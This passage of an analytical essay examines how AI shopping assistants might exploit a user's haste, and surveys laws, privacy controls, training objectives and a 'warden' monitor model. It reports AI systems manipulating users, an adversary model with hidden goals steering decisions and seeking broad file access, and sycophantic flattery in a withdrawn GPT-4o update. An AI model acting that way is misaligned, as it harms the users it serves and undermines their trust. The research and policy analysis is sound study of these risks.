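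Under the settlement, automatic refunds went to people who had joined Prime through the disputed screens and then used no more than three of its benefits in any year. Light use was taken as a sign that someone had not really wanted the membership. A regulator could likewise take returned clothes as a sign that the buyer had not really wanted them, though both signs are imperfect.

American law comes closer to addressing Ana's problem when the product is a loan. Since 2010, federal law has prohibited "abusive" practices in consumer finance, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests. The rule doesn't cover the sale of the coat itself, but it could apply if the assistant used Ana's haste to sell her an instalment loan for the coat, even if everything it told her were true.

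### State laws on chatbots

States have regulated chatbots mainly to prevent suicide, emotional dependence and harm to children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. For users of all ages, operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

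An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law does not address exploiting a bias to sell, whether through a lie or a true statement. Its enforcement rule is stronger than its duties, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

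New York went further for minors with S9051B, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026. The bill began in January 2026 with the heading "Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, explains that it restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18, including flattery, simulated emotions and unsolicited emotional questions. The law can cover general-purpose assistants, and operators must treat every user as a child until they have established that the user is an adult.

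Under one of its provisions, if a minor tells a chatbot something about her health, wellbeing or personal matters, the operator may not use it more than twelve hours later or in a later session. Suppose Ana were sixteen and had told the assistant last week that she can't resist a coat that is nearly sold out. The assistant could not use this to sell to her tonight, whether or not the coat was scarce, and nobody would have to prove manipulation. But it might not be allowed to remind her of this weakness either. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives a more serious example, which Brinsa repeats. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, and the law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her.

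The provision concerns information acquired from the user about personal matters, so it would apply less clearly if the assistant had worked out her haste from purchases instead.

| Law | Whom it protects | Would it cover Ana's shopping assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra duties toward known minors | Probably not |
| New York's S9051B | Users under 18, and others until the operator establishes their age | Possibly, but not once it knows that she is an adult |
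| China's rules on human-like AI | Users in mainland China of services offering sustained emotional interaction | Not if it only helps with shopping and budgeting |

### China's duty to notice dependence

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibit manipulation and require providers to notice when users are in trouble. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) lists the banned activities, which include pandering excessively to users, encouraging emotional dependence, and using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency, providers also may not make it a goal of the service to control users' psychology or cause dependence.

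The same rules require providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence. When providers find that a user is becoming dependent, they must remind her, with a pop-up or something similarly noticeable, that the replies come from an AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that platforms must detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis.

The duty to protect users gives providers a reason to build a user model that makes the banned conduct easier. To notice dependence, a provider has to estimate it, perhaps from how long and how late users talk and how they react when the conversation ends. A companion app could use that estimate to show the required warning, but also to choose which users get a reply that makes them feel guilty for leaving or an offer to pay for more messages.

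Providers could avoid this problem by not detecting users' weaknesses, but then a lonely person who talks to an AI companion all night would get no help. The rules instead restrict how providers use what they detect. Providers must give users control over their personal data, prevent its misuse, and not manipulate users. This approach is reasonable if someone can check how the system's estimate of a user's weaknesses affects its replies. Providers must also send users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, which avoids the problem because it only requires timing the session.

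The rules exempt customer support, work and education services unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, so Ana's assistant would probably be exempt. If it were also her companion, the ban on leading users into unreasonable decisions might apply. The ban would be easier to apply to the lie than to the true statement, because an accurate stock figure doesn't obviously manipulate her emotions. An authority would also need grounds beyond the purchase itself for calling her decision to buy a coat unreasonable.

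### Problems of proof

Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court or authority can require a trader to prove its factual claims. This helps if a company's AI assistant tells a customer that only two coats are left when the warehouse holds two hundred. But if the claim is true, the company can meet the requirement by producing its stock record. The company may still have done wrong by choosing that fact for that customer at that hour. A single conversation can't show that it chose the fact this way, because the assistant might have told everyone the same thing.

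It is also hard to show that the message caused a particular purchase. Suppose Ana would buy a coat on 55 of 100 such evenings if the assistant said nothing about stock, and on 80 if it did. If the message never puts her off buying, it causes 25 of the 80 purchases, or about 31%. A court that asks whether the message more likely than not caused a given purchase would have to say no for all 80, even though the message caused 25 of them. If she would have bought on only 30 evenings without the message, it would have caused 50 of the 80 purchases, or 62.5%, and the court would say yes every time.

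This affects claims for damages more than enforcement by regulators, because under the 2005 directive regulators need to show only that a practice is likely to change consumers' decisions. Regulators are also better placed to deal with small losses. Few people would sue over 20 euros, and Ana may not know that she has a complaint. If the assistant costs a million customers 20 euros each, they lose 20 million euros in total, but each customer sees only one purchase she probably shouldn't have made. EU law lets consumer organisations bring collective claims, though they still need evidence of a pattern.

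The best evidence of a company's intent is usually internal. The percentages in the example are predictions that a good user model would contain, but sales tests, instructions to the assistant and training objectives could show whether the company meant to exploit haste. In the Amazon case, the FTC was able to cite internal messages in which employees discussed customers who had joined Prime without meaning to. A company that only trains its assistant to earn commissions may have no such messages, because nobody decided to target people who rush.

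Ana could use a privacy request to obtain her own profile and message log, but not the other customers' logs, which she would need to tell whether the assistant treats her differently. A regulator can demand those records or test the assistant from outside with a paired audit. But it needs a reason to investigate, and true stock figures rarely prompt complaints. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that requiring regulators to establish unfairness through complex assessments has done little to stop dark patterns, and prefers outright bans. Banning false scarcity notices is sound, but banning true ones would also withhold stock figures from customers who want them, including Ana when she has slept on the decision and still wants the coat.

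## Limits on what the system infers, stores and shares

Safeguards that act on the user model itself are appealing because, if the model doesn't record that Ana rushes, nobody has to prove afterwards why her assistant mentioned the stock. The mildest of these safeguards leaves the model in place and lets her see it.

### Letting people see their model

Tutoring software modelled its users' weaknesses long before chatbots did. A tutoring program keeps a model of each student, such as a record that she can add fractions but struggles with decimals, and uses it to pick the next exercise. From the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that people should be able to inspect such a model, including the evidence for each entry and what the program does with it. Susan Bull, a researcher in Britain, also let students dispute the entries. In a program for learners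 of Portuguese that she built with Helen Pain, the student saw the program's estimate of how well she knew a rule next to her own. If the two disagreed, she could take a short test to show that she was right.

A grammar test can settle that kind of dispute, and both the student and the tutor's designers want her to learn. Ana has no such test to show that she reacts sensibly to scarcity, and the company may earn more if she reacts badly. But seeing the entry "buys within minutes when stock is low" could help her even if she changes nothing, because it gives her much the same information as the assistant's reminder.

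Kay and Bull worked with explicit user models. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard built a dashboard for an implicit user model inside the open chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B. It displayed estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, based on the chat model's internal activity.

To get examples with known answers for reading these traits, the researchers had language models play users with a given trait. They recorded the chatbot's internal activity during these conversations. At any one layer of the network, this activity is a long list of numbers, h. For each value of a trait, such as "older adult", they trained a probe, a simple classifier with a list of weights, w, one for each number in h. A high value of w · h (each number times its weight, added up) suggests that the user is an older adult. Adding a multiple of w to h while the chatbot writes its reply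 pushes it to answer as if the user were an older adult, even though the conversation hasn't changed. The researchers trained separate probes for reading and for steering. Users saw the readings beside the chat and could set a trait to a different value.

Nineteen people then asked the chatbot for everyday advice, using an ordinary chat window, a dashboard they could only read, and one they could change. They liked seeing the readings, and the controls made them feel more in charge. They also used the controls to look for bias. One participant who asked for a ten-day travel plan got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Some were uneasy that the chatbot was guessing such things at all. It guessed women's gender wrong more often than men's. The study shows that people can discover how a trait affects their answers by changing it and asking again, but it didn't test whether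 a dashboard protects anyone from a sales pitch.

Later work has cast doubt on the readings. The published probes for reading traits were 94% to 98% accurate, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, because the simulated users had revealed their traits in what they wrote. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the chatbot forms a model of its user, or rule it out. The steering results, which Garg did not test, are better evidence because changing the chatbot's internal activity changed its answers.

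Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial examples, in which users stated their traits openly, scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar examples but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Their own tool, trained on natural conversations, did much better on them. When they used it to change a trait in one of the three models, the model's answer about that trait changed 78% of the time, versus 13% for a random edit of the same size. Its answers about other traits also changed 37% of the time. A user who corrected the chatbot's inference about her income might unknowingly change its inference about her education.

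A dashboard like this also shows only the traits its designers thought of. Holmov and colleagues chose thirteen, including income and emotional state, and none of them corresponds to Ana's haste. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs no such list. One language model describes another's internal activity in ordinary words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The descriptions mention traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context indicates them. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker.

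These descriptions sometimes include invented details, but the general theme is usually right. An engineer can check a doubtful description by other means, but Ana couldn't easily check a line saying she is "anxious about missing out", and might believe it.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror that would address some of this, though nobody has yet shown that it works. Users could ask what the system has inferred about their recurring behaviour and decisions, see which past interactions each inference relates to, and weaken it. Ana could trace "buys fast" to a single evening when she was shopping for her sister.

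Showing users the system's model of them does not by itself block any route to exploitation, because they still have to notice the problem and act on it. Ana might read her profile at noon and still rush at half past ten. In the heart-rate study, telling people about the sensing did not clearly reduce how far their opinions moved. If Ana uses the controls to make the assistant treat her as patient, she may escape the sales pressure, but she will probably lose the warning too.

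### Where the profile is kept and who can read it

Limits on storage and access don't depend on Ana's attention. To see where they could apply, it helps to follow her data through the system. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, adapt an established method for this to systems such as chatbots. Engineers draw the components, the data stores and the flows between them, then check the diagram for privacy threats, such as disclosing data or linking records about the same person. For Ana's assistant, the diagram would contain these flows:

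1. Her messages, purchases and returns go into a log.
2. A background process reads the log and writes her profile.
3. When she asks about a coat, a search component picks notes from the profile and passes them to the language model with her question.
4. The language model gets prices, stock figures and commissions from the shop's catalogue and writes a reply.
5. Her reaction goes into the log, and perhaps also to the advertising system and into the data for training the next model.

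Several controls limit what the profile contains or where it is.

| Control | What it prevents | What Ana loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the entry about haste | Later use or theft of that entry | The warning based on it | The background process writes it again from the same log |
| Expiry after 90 days | Use of outdated notes, and theft of a long history | Warnings about things she buys once a year, such as coats | Each hurried purchase creates a fresh entry |
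| Storing the profile only on her phone | Sale of the profile by the company or a new owner, and theft of every customer's profile at once | Her history, if she loses the phone without a backup | Notes reach the company whenever its servers need them to write a reply |

Deletion and expiry have to cover the profile, the log and any copies. Privacy law gives Ana some rights to have this data deleted, but an advertiser may hold its own list of customers who buy quickly, and the assistant's settings don't affect that list.

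Storing the profile on the user's phone works best if the language model runs there too. If it doesn't, the company's servers could send two draft replies, one that opens with the stock figure and one that suggests waiting, and the phone could choose between them without revealing why. But local storage doesn't restrict how the app uses the profile. An app that earns commissions could use it to pick the draft more likely to lead to a sale.

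The most promising control is to separate advice from selling. In step 4, a single language model has information about both Ana's haste and the company's commission. The company could instead use two components. The adviser would have access to her profile but not to commissions, and the company wouldn't train it to increase sales. The seller would receive the commissions and the request for a winter coat in her size, but not her profile. In the earlier formula, h would then be available only to the component whose U is Ana's benefit, not to the one whose U is the commission.

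Separation would prevent advertising based on the profile, and Ana would still get the warning. A small drawback is that the seller might offer coats above her spending limit, but the adviser could remove those before she saw them. Separation wouldn't stop an adviser trained on user ratings from learning to flatter her.

Information about the user can still leak across the boundary. An adviser that looks for coats has to send the seller a request, and "a coat under 150 euros, not nearly sold out" reveals something about Ana. The adviser's choices reveal more over time. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) examines how an observer without access to an assistant's memory can guess what it contains and test that guess against the assistant's visible choices. A seller might notice that Ana's adviser keeps rejecting coats that are nearly sold out and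 guess the reason. The guess could be wrong, because a choice may also reflect the request or the way the adviser treats everyone.

Even if the separation worked perfectly, the seller could still use tricks that work on most people. In the earlier low-stock notice example, separation would remove the 2 points of extra sales that came from the user model and leave the other 10. The company would also be responsible for enforcing the separation on itself, since it runs both components and could reconnect them.

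### Why relevance is a poor rule for choosing memories

The search component in step 3 can also limit what the language model sees. Most systems choose memories by similarity. They turn the user's message and each stored note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists, and pass the closest matches to the model. The note "buys fast when stock is low" matches a question about a nearly sold-out coat equally closely whether the assistant will use the note to warn Ana or to sell to her.

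Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested what happens when memory systems select notes by similarity. They gave four systems truthful notes about users and ran them with six language models. On 200 test cases about sycophancy, the models failed about 19% of the time on average without memory, and roughly twice as often with it. The increase varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 went from 2.5% to at most 8.5%, while the much smaller Qwen-3-8B went from 30.5% to as much as 90%. In another test, notes from one part of a user's life influenced answers about an unrelated part. The researchers argue that telling a model to ignore an unsuitable note isn't enough, because the note is already in the text the model is working from.

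Zhang and colleagues' remedy is MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory and the language model. It takes the user's message and a stored note as input, then scales down the parts of the note's numerical representation that seem unsuitable for the task. The system then ranks the notes again by similarity. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can also use tools, MemGate cut leakage between parts of a user's life from 27% to 3.5%. The assistant's score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter wasn't simply blocking everything. One reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini both wrote the filter's training examples and judged the leakage.

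The larger problem for Ana is that the filter selects notes by their relevance to the task, regardless of whose interests the reply will serve. If the task is "help the customer choose a coat", her haste is relevant both to good advice and to a quick sale. The filter also controls only which notes reach the language model, which receives the full text of each one. A better rule would apply separation of access to each note, by attaching a permitted purpose ("use only for budgeting advice") and withholding the note from any component with another purpose.

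### Keeping human weaknesses out of training

A more radical approach is to stop language models from learning about human weaknesses. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that lawmakers ban the use of behavioural economics and neuroscience research in training data. The ban would cover work on framing, loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring and the pull of immediate rewards, among other subjects. Developers would have to document their compliance and open random samples of their data to inspection, and governments could pay hackers to find banned knowledge in finished models.

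Skladany argues that controls on output are weak because users keep finding ways around them and subtle manipulation is hard to recognise in any single reply. In Skladany's view, removing material before training is simpler than trying to anticipate every harmful answer.

Some evidence suggests that filtering training data can work for narrow technical subjects. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from training data and trained models on the rest. The models showed much less knowledge of the subject and were hard to retrain on it, with no visible loss of other abilities. But they could still use such information when someone included it in the prompt. A model trained without any papers on loss aversion could likewise retrieve and use one through a web search.

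Human weakness is also a much broader subject than weapons biology. Novels, advice columns and product reviews often describe people who bought something in a hurry and regretted it. A model trained on these could predict Ana's haste even if its training data never included the term "scarcity bias". Exploitation doesn't require such text either. Dezfouli and colleagues built adversaries that learned from records of people's choices how to steer them, and a persuasion profile is only a record of which messages worked. Skladany concedes that AI might rediscover our weaknesses from the way people communicate, but argues that this is no excuse for doing nothing now.

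The harm the ban would do weakens that reply. A model without this research would be worse at explaining to Ana why she rushes or suggesting remedies that researchers have tested, and less useful to a regulator looking for dark patterns. Skladany would allow exceptions for medicine and public health, and for specialised educational tools kept apart from other AI systems. Ana would still lose the help, because she uses an ordinary assistant for shopping and budgeting. A company that wanted to exploit her could keep testing which messages sell. The ban would therefore do more to prevent honest correction than deliberate exploitation, though it might make it a little harder for a model to drift into manipulation on its own.

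### Can the assistant infer the weakness again?

One objection to any limit on stored knowledge is that a capable model can work out a person's weakness again from new messages. Suppose Ana deletes her whole history, then asks twice in two minutes whether a coat is still available. The assistant might recognise her haste from those messages alone.

Models can infer a good deal from short texts. *Language Models Model Us*, a blog post, warns that models' ability to infer an author's traits quickly would help a manipulative system. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* adds that people can manipulate each other with only a rough idea of what the other person is like. According to Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. Some models are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when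 they infer that a particular well-known AI researcher is asking. Ana isn't famous, so her style is unlikely to reveal her name. The more relevant evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to tell from conversation alone which users would reward bad advice, though it made many mistakes.

Deleting records achieves less when the system can quickly infer the weakness again. The shop described earlier has two equally common types of customer, and the right message gets 60% to buy while the wrong one gets 40%. Suppose the shop has deleted its records and then sends a customer one low-stock notice. If she buys, it assumes that such notices work on her, and if she doesn't, it assumes that praise from other customers would work better. It will be right 60% of the time, so 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% of customers will buy after its next message. Being right 90% of the time would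 raise this to 58%, but takes about forty observed reactions. With no information the figure is 50%, so in this example deletion removes three quarters of the shop's gain from a long record.

The calculation assumes that the shop learns only from purchases. If Ana writes "I always panic when things sell out", the shop could learn as much from that sentence as from the forty reactions. Deletion therefore protects people best against exploitation of habits that show only over months, such as a pattern of returns, and does less for someone whose loneliness or anxiety is obvious from her first message. Deleting a profile also prevents anyone from stealing it later, and an assistant that forgets Ana between conversations can't plan to message her late in the evening.

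To stop a new inference from affecting the reply, a safeguard has to act while the model is writing. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried this with demographic cues. They gave models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a holiday or a slang term, and then asked for film recommendations. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two conversations to find a direction for each hint. Removing that direction while the model wrote its answer could suppress the hint's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse.

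Removing one trait's influence without disturbing another's worked only for some models and traits. Nobody appears to have tried it with a trait like haste, which may not correspond to a single direction. The company would also have to remove the trait's influence only when the assistant is selling, or Ana would lose the warning too.

Deletion may even reduce the help Ana gets more than it reduces the seller's sales. The system may be able to tell from a few messages tonight that she is in a hurry, but it won't learn her monthly limit or her returns unless she mentions them, which she probably won't do when she is in a hurry.

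## Duties, training rules and monitors that limit use

The company could restrict how the assistant uses its record of Ana's haste rather than delete the record. Lawyers and doctors have long posed a similar problem for the law, because they can't help someone without learning things they could use against that person.

### The duty of loyalty

The law requires fiduciaries to act for their client's benefit. Jack Balkin (2015), a law professor at Yale, proposed treating many online services as "information fiduciaries", because they encourage users to trust them but keep their own operations secret. Balkin's *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* gives these companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The first two require a company to secure its users' data and share it only with recipients who accept the same duties. Loyalty forbids it from seeking an advantage at its users' expense.

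Balkin calls influence manipulative if it preys on someone's emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge, benefits the influencer, and leaves the person worse off. If the company uses Ana's record to hurry her into buying a coat she regrets, that probably meets all three conditions. The company couldn't defend itself by pointing to its privacy policy, because the duty applies whatever the policy says. But if Ana is happy with the coat for years, she isn't worse off, so the last condition isn't met. El-Sayed and colleagues would still object, because they count damage to the decision itself as a harm. Balkin would let the company show Ana targeted advertisements, as long as it didn't use them to manipulate her.

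In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose prohibiting companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The rule applies to the design, so a company that built its assistant to earn commissions from Ana's haste would breach the duty even if she loved what she bought. She couldn't waive the duty. But it covers only what she entrusts to the service, so a dating app, in their example, wouldn't have to make sure that its users brush their teeth.

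Loyalty can mean following a person's instructions or serving their best interests, and Ana's instructions conflict. In spring she asked the assistant to keep her to a monthly limit, and tonight she tells it to buy the coat. A lawyer generally has to follow a client's wishes even when they look like a mistake. Richards and Hartzog prefer the best-interests standard for most digital services, because ordinary users rarely understand the technology well enough to instruct it, though they accept that this standard is somewhat paternalistic. An email service that followed it might keep a deleted message briefly in case the user regretted deleting it. By the same logic, the assistant could hold Ana's order overnight.

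A loyalty duty would also make it easier to sue. American federal courts require a concrete injury, which is hard to show when each customer loses 20 dollars. Richards and Hartzog argue that the breach of loyalty would itself be the injury. A customer would still have to prove that the company had exploited her haste.

### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

Lina Khan and David Pozen, who wrote *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, are the best-known critics of Balkin's proposal. In their introduction to a *Symposium* on the article, they point out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Users' and shareholders' interests will often conflict, so new duties to users could divide the directors' loyalties. Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company will put users first while only advertisers pay it. They worry that lawmakers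 would adopt the fiduciary label and then neglect stronger reforms, such as those aimed at the companies' market power.

Andrew Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the duties would fall on different parties, since the company would owe loyalty to its users and its directors would owe it to the shareholders. These companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must keep the company within the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. The asset manager BlackRock already owes fiduciary duties to the investors it advises, and nobody has suggested that this conflicts with its directors' duties to shareholders. Richards and Hartzog add that a federal loyalty law would override conflicting state company law, as the federal minimum wage does.

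These replies answer the legal objection well, but the financial conflict remains. As long as Ana's assistant is funded by commissions, the company has a reason to interpret her best interests narrowly and to insist that she wanted the coat. Tuch argues that fiduciary law exists because of such temptations, and that if the duty forced companies to change how they make money, Khan and Pozen should welcome it. That is fair, but much would depend on enforcement. Existing duties wouldn't help Ana. Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, argue that Delaware law already requires directors to look after the data their business depends on, but directors owe that duty to the company, not to its users.

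### Proposals for AI assistants

Conversational assistants currently have no fiduciary duty to their users, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). The paper argues that a loyal assistant would have to disclose its conflicts of interest, eliminate them or refuse to serve the user. Disclosure is probably the weakest of these options, since it didn't reduce the chatbot's influence in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. It identifies a possible breach of loyalty when a company gives an assistant secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A hidden instruction to mention low stock to customers who rush would be an example if the customer had asked for help spending less.

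*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer. It allows developers to profit and consider commercial factors, unless doing so "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". The word "exclusively" could be a large loophole for Ana's company, because a true stock figure is useful to nearly every customer.

North Carolina lawmakers have proposed a legal duty of loyalty for chatbots. Senate Bill 624 would prohibit chatbot companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*. The wording is close to Richards and Hartzog's. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists the bill as introduced in 2025 but not as passed. The General Assembly's *Amendment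 House Bill 301* (2026), proposed by a state senator, would add a duty of loyalty for chatbots to another bill.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for three consumer and privacy groups, never mentions loyalty but might protect Ana better. It would let a company infer or use a person's "emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities" only as far as necessary to fulfil that person's express request. If Ana has asked for help with her spending limit, the assistant could use her haste to warn her but not to sell to her. The company's best argument would be that buying quickly is a habit and not an emotional vulnerability. The bill would also ban the use of chat logs to choose or customise advertisements. It defines an advertisement to include any statement that promotes a product in return for payment from the seller, so a sales pitch that earns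 the company a commission would probably count.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published rules for how the companies' models should behave. Both companies use these rules in training and revise them from time to time.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or "selective emphasis". By default, models also shouldn't withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, which could include Ana's record of returns. But if a shop instructs the assistant to sell coats, the agenda is the shop's. The Model Spec ranks a business's instructions below OpenAI's own rules and above the user's, so the shop may tell the assistant to promote its products. The main protection against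 exploitation is then OpenAI's general commitment not to let its models be used for targeted manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 addresses Ana's case more directly. It tells Claude not to influence people with techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses", and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. For example, they can't make it manipulate users through false urgency, such as a lie about stock. The broader rule against exploiting weaknesses also seems to forbid choosing to open with a true "only two left" because Ana rushes. Claude would still have to judge whether it was exploiting her haste or giving her a fact she would want.

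A published rule is not evidence that a model follows it. In February 2025, OpenAI added an instruction not to be sycophantic to the Model Spec. In April, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Training had rewarded the behavior that the rule prohibited, and OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

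### Objectives that don't reward influence

Developers could instead change what training rewards. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied programs that choose content for people. A program that maximises engagement over months can benefit from changing people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then trained the recommender to maximise, in simplified form,

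engagement − λD

Here D is the distance between the preferences the system is predicted to produce and a set the designers consider safe, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

Designers have to choose the safe preferences, which serve as the "no influence" baseline. Suppose clothes make up 20% of what Ana looks at in January, and the model predicts that by December the share will be 60% with a system that maximises sales and 35% if the system doesn't interfere. The sales system has shifted her tastes by 40 points if the baseline is her tastes in January, but by 25 points if it is how they would have developed anyway. The January baseline would penalise the assistant for going along with a change it didn't cause, such as Ana needing better clothes for a new job. The other baseline is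 fairer but harder to estimate, because nobody has observed Ana living without advertisements and recommendations.

The penalty would also not apply in the coat example, because Ana already rushes when stock is low and the assistant can exploit that without changing her preferences.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) describe a method that could cover that evening in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designers mark part of the situation as "delicate", meaning that the system shouldn't use it as a means to an end. For Ana, this could be how hurried she feels, which we can call s. A message x can affect her decision directly, by telling her something about the coat, or indirectly, by changing s. Ordinary training rewards both effects. A path-specific objective scores the message as if s had the value it would have had after some baseline message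 x₀:

Σ P(y | x, s(x₀)) U(y)

This is the earlier formula for choosing a message, with her hurry held at the baseline level. The table shows, with invented numbers, how the choice of baseline affects the result if the company earns 10 euros from a sale.

| What the assistant says first | Ordinary objective | Baseline is a plain description of the coat | Baseline is the shop's usual low-stock notice |
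|---|---|---|---|
| "Only two left" | 8 euros | 5.50 euros | 8 euros |
| "The lining is wool" | 6 euros | 6 euros | 7.50 euros |

If the baseline is a plain description, the assistant gets no credit for hurrying Ana, so it scores higher by telling her about the lining. But if the shop uses its usual notice as the baseline, that notice already hurries Ana, and showing the stock figure scores higher again. A company could therefore adopt the method and keep exploiting her by calling its current practice normal.

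The method removes the reward for hurrying Ana, but the assistant could still hurry her by accident. It would also remove the reward for calming her down, which is how the reminder of her returns is supposed to work. The company could keep that second reward by applying the restriction only to the commission and rewarding the assistant separately for helping her, but then it would have to define what helps her. No published trial appears to have tested either method in a commercial shopping assistant.

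### A second model that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) left the persuasive model unchanged and added a second language model, the "warden", to advise the user. The warden reads the conversation as it happens. When it detects manipulation, it privately sends the user a short warning and a suggested action. It can't see the persuasive model's private reasoning, and it can't block or change messages.

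In a test of the warden, 120 people each made four decisions with the help of an AI. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the other two it was honest. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations and the others had none. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Without a warden, the adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4% of the time.

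| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Drop in its success rate with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Choosing a plan to present to a board | The bold plan, which the data suggested was worse | 38 points |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |

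The warden also made people suspicious of honest help. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. The warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering in the hiring task, and it sometimes treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as manipulation in the investment task. Some errors were mild. For instance, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send the specific files it needed.

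Whether the warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. If only 50 in 1,000 were manipulative in real life and the effects stayed the same, the warden would prevent about 17 bad decisions in those 50 conversations and cause about 82 in the other 950. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. It would therefore make more sense for someone dealing with a salesperson's chatbot than for someone asking for a recipe.

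The experiment also doesn't show why the warden worked. People may have followed its advice, or its alerts may have put them on guard. Giving another group vague alerts at random moments would help separate these explanations.

In one of each person's two adversarial conversations, the adversary received the person's scores on five personality traits and their answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This did not significantly raise its success rate in any of the four decisions. The estimated effect ranged from a 19-point drop in hiring to a 20-point rise in the board pitch, so the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The profile also didn't include how the person had responded to influence before, which Ana's company does know about her.

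### Weaker wardens and simulated users

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users, across 14 kinds of decision. In the main set, adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also reduced honest assistants' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than in the human study.

To see how capable a warden has to be, the researchers tested models of different strengths from one family as wardens. The adversary was always the family's strongest model, and the simulated user was its weakest.

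| Warden | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| As strong as the adversary | 10.8% |

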